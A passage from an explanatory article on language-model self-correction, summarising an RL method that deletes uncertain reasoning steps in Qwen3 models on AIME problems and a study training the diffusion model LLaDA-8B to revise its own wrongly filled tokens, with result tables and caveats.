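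The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 51,000 mathematics problems and compared the method with four other forms of reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a US school competition, Qwen3-8B solved an average of 57.5 per cent of problems with the method and 53.8 per cent with the best alternative. On the 2026 AIME the lead was only half a percentage point. Allowing five deletions instead of one raised the 2024 score from 54.3 to 57.5 per cent.

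Results were more mixed for the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. This share was 77 per cent on the 2024 AIME, no better than the alternatives, and 80 per cent on the 2025 AIME, well above them. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the share by about 3 points.

Accuracy rose in these results, but the study didn't measure whether the deleted segments contained errors or whether the model became more likely to withdraw a claim. Deletion removes the claim from the text, so the model doesn't have to learn to discount it. Uncertainty is also an imperfect sign of error. Chakrabarti found that it rises at the first false claim and soon falls again, so the method may detect a chain of false claims as it starts but is less likely to detect one that is already established.

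### Revising text in diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with every position masked and fill in the text over many passes, predicting every position on each pass. This means they can change tokens they have already filled in, which left-to-right models can't do, but the usual procedure keeps each token fixed once it is filled in.

In *Revise, Don't Freeze*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, change tokens it had already filled in. After each pass, their procedure keeps only the predictions with the highest confidence and masks the rest, even at positions that were already filled. This made the model worse, because it tended to predict its own wrong tokens again. In training, every visible token had come from the original text, so the model had never seen its own mistakes as context.

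The remedy trains the model to treat its visible tokens as "hypotheses rather than fixed context". The program masks part of a real text and has the model fill the gaps. It keeps the 30 per cent of guesses the model was most confident in and masks the others again. The model then has to predict the original text both at the masked positions and at those where its guesses were kept. Half of the training steps use the ordinary method, so that the model doesn't forget how to fill gaps. The procedure took 500 steps, about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

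The researchers then examined positions where the model's most confident guess had been wrong:

| | Kept the wrong token | Restored the original | Chose another wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.1% | 9.2% | 20.7% |
| After training | 17.0% | 50.2% | 32.8% |

This measures entrenchment directly, as the padlock experiment measured delusion. Accuracy also improved here. The next table shows the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 64 passes.

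| | Tokens stay fixed | Tokens can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 48.0% |
| After training | 52.8% | 68.3% |

Neither change helped on its own. The new procedure needed a model that could identify its own doubtful tokens, and the training helped only when the procedure let the model replace them. The training also failed to improve two other methods of revising text, one of which got slightly worse. Scores on programming tasks rose too, but on one of them the original model still did better with 256 passes, scoring 39.2 per cent against 36.6.

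The first table counts a token as wrong if it differs from the original text, so some of the errors may have been acceptable alternatives. It also leaves out positions where the guess was right, and a model that had learned to change its text too often would replace some of those correct guesses. The better scores suggest such overcorrection wasn't a serious problem, but they all come from single runs with one model. Yu and colleagues point out that the method corrects local mistakes, such as a wrong unit or digit, and can't reorganise an argument that needs a different approach.
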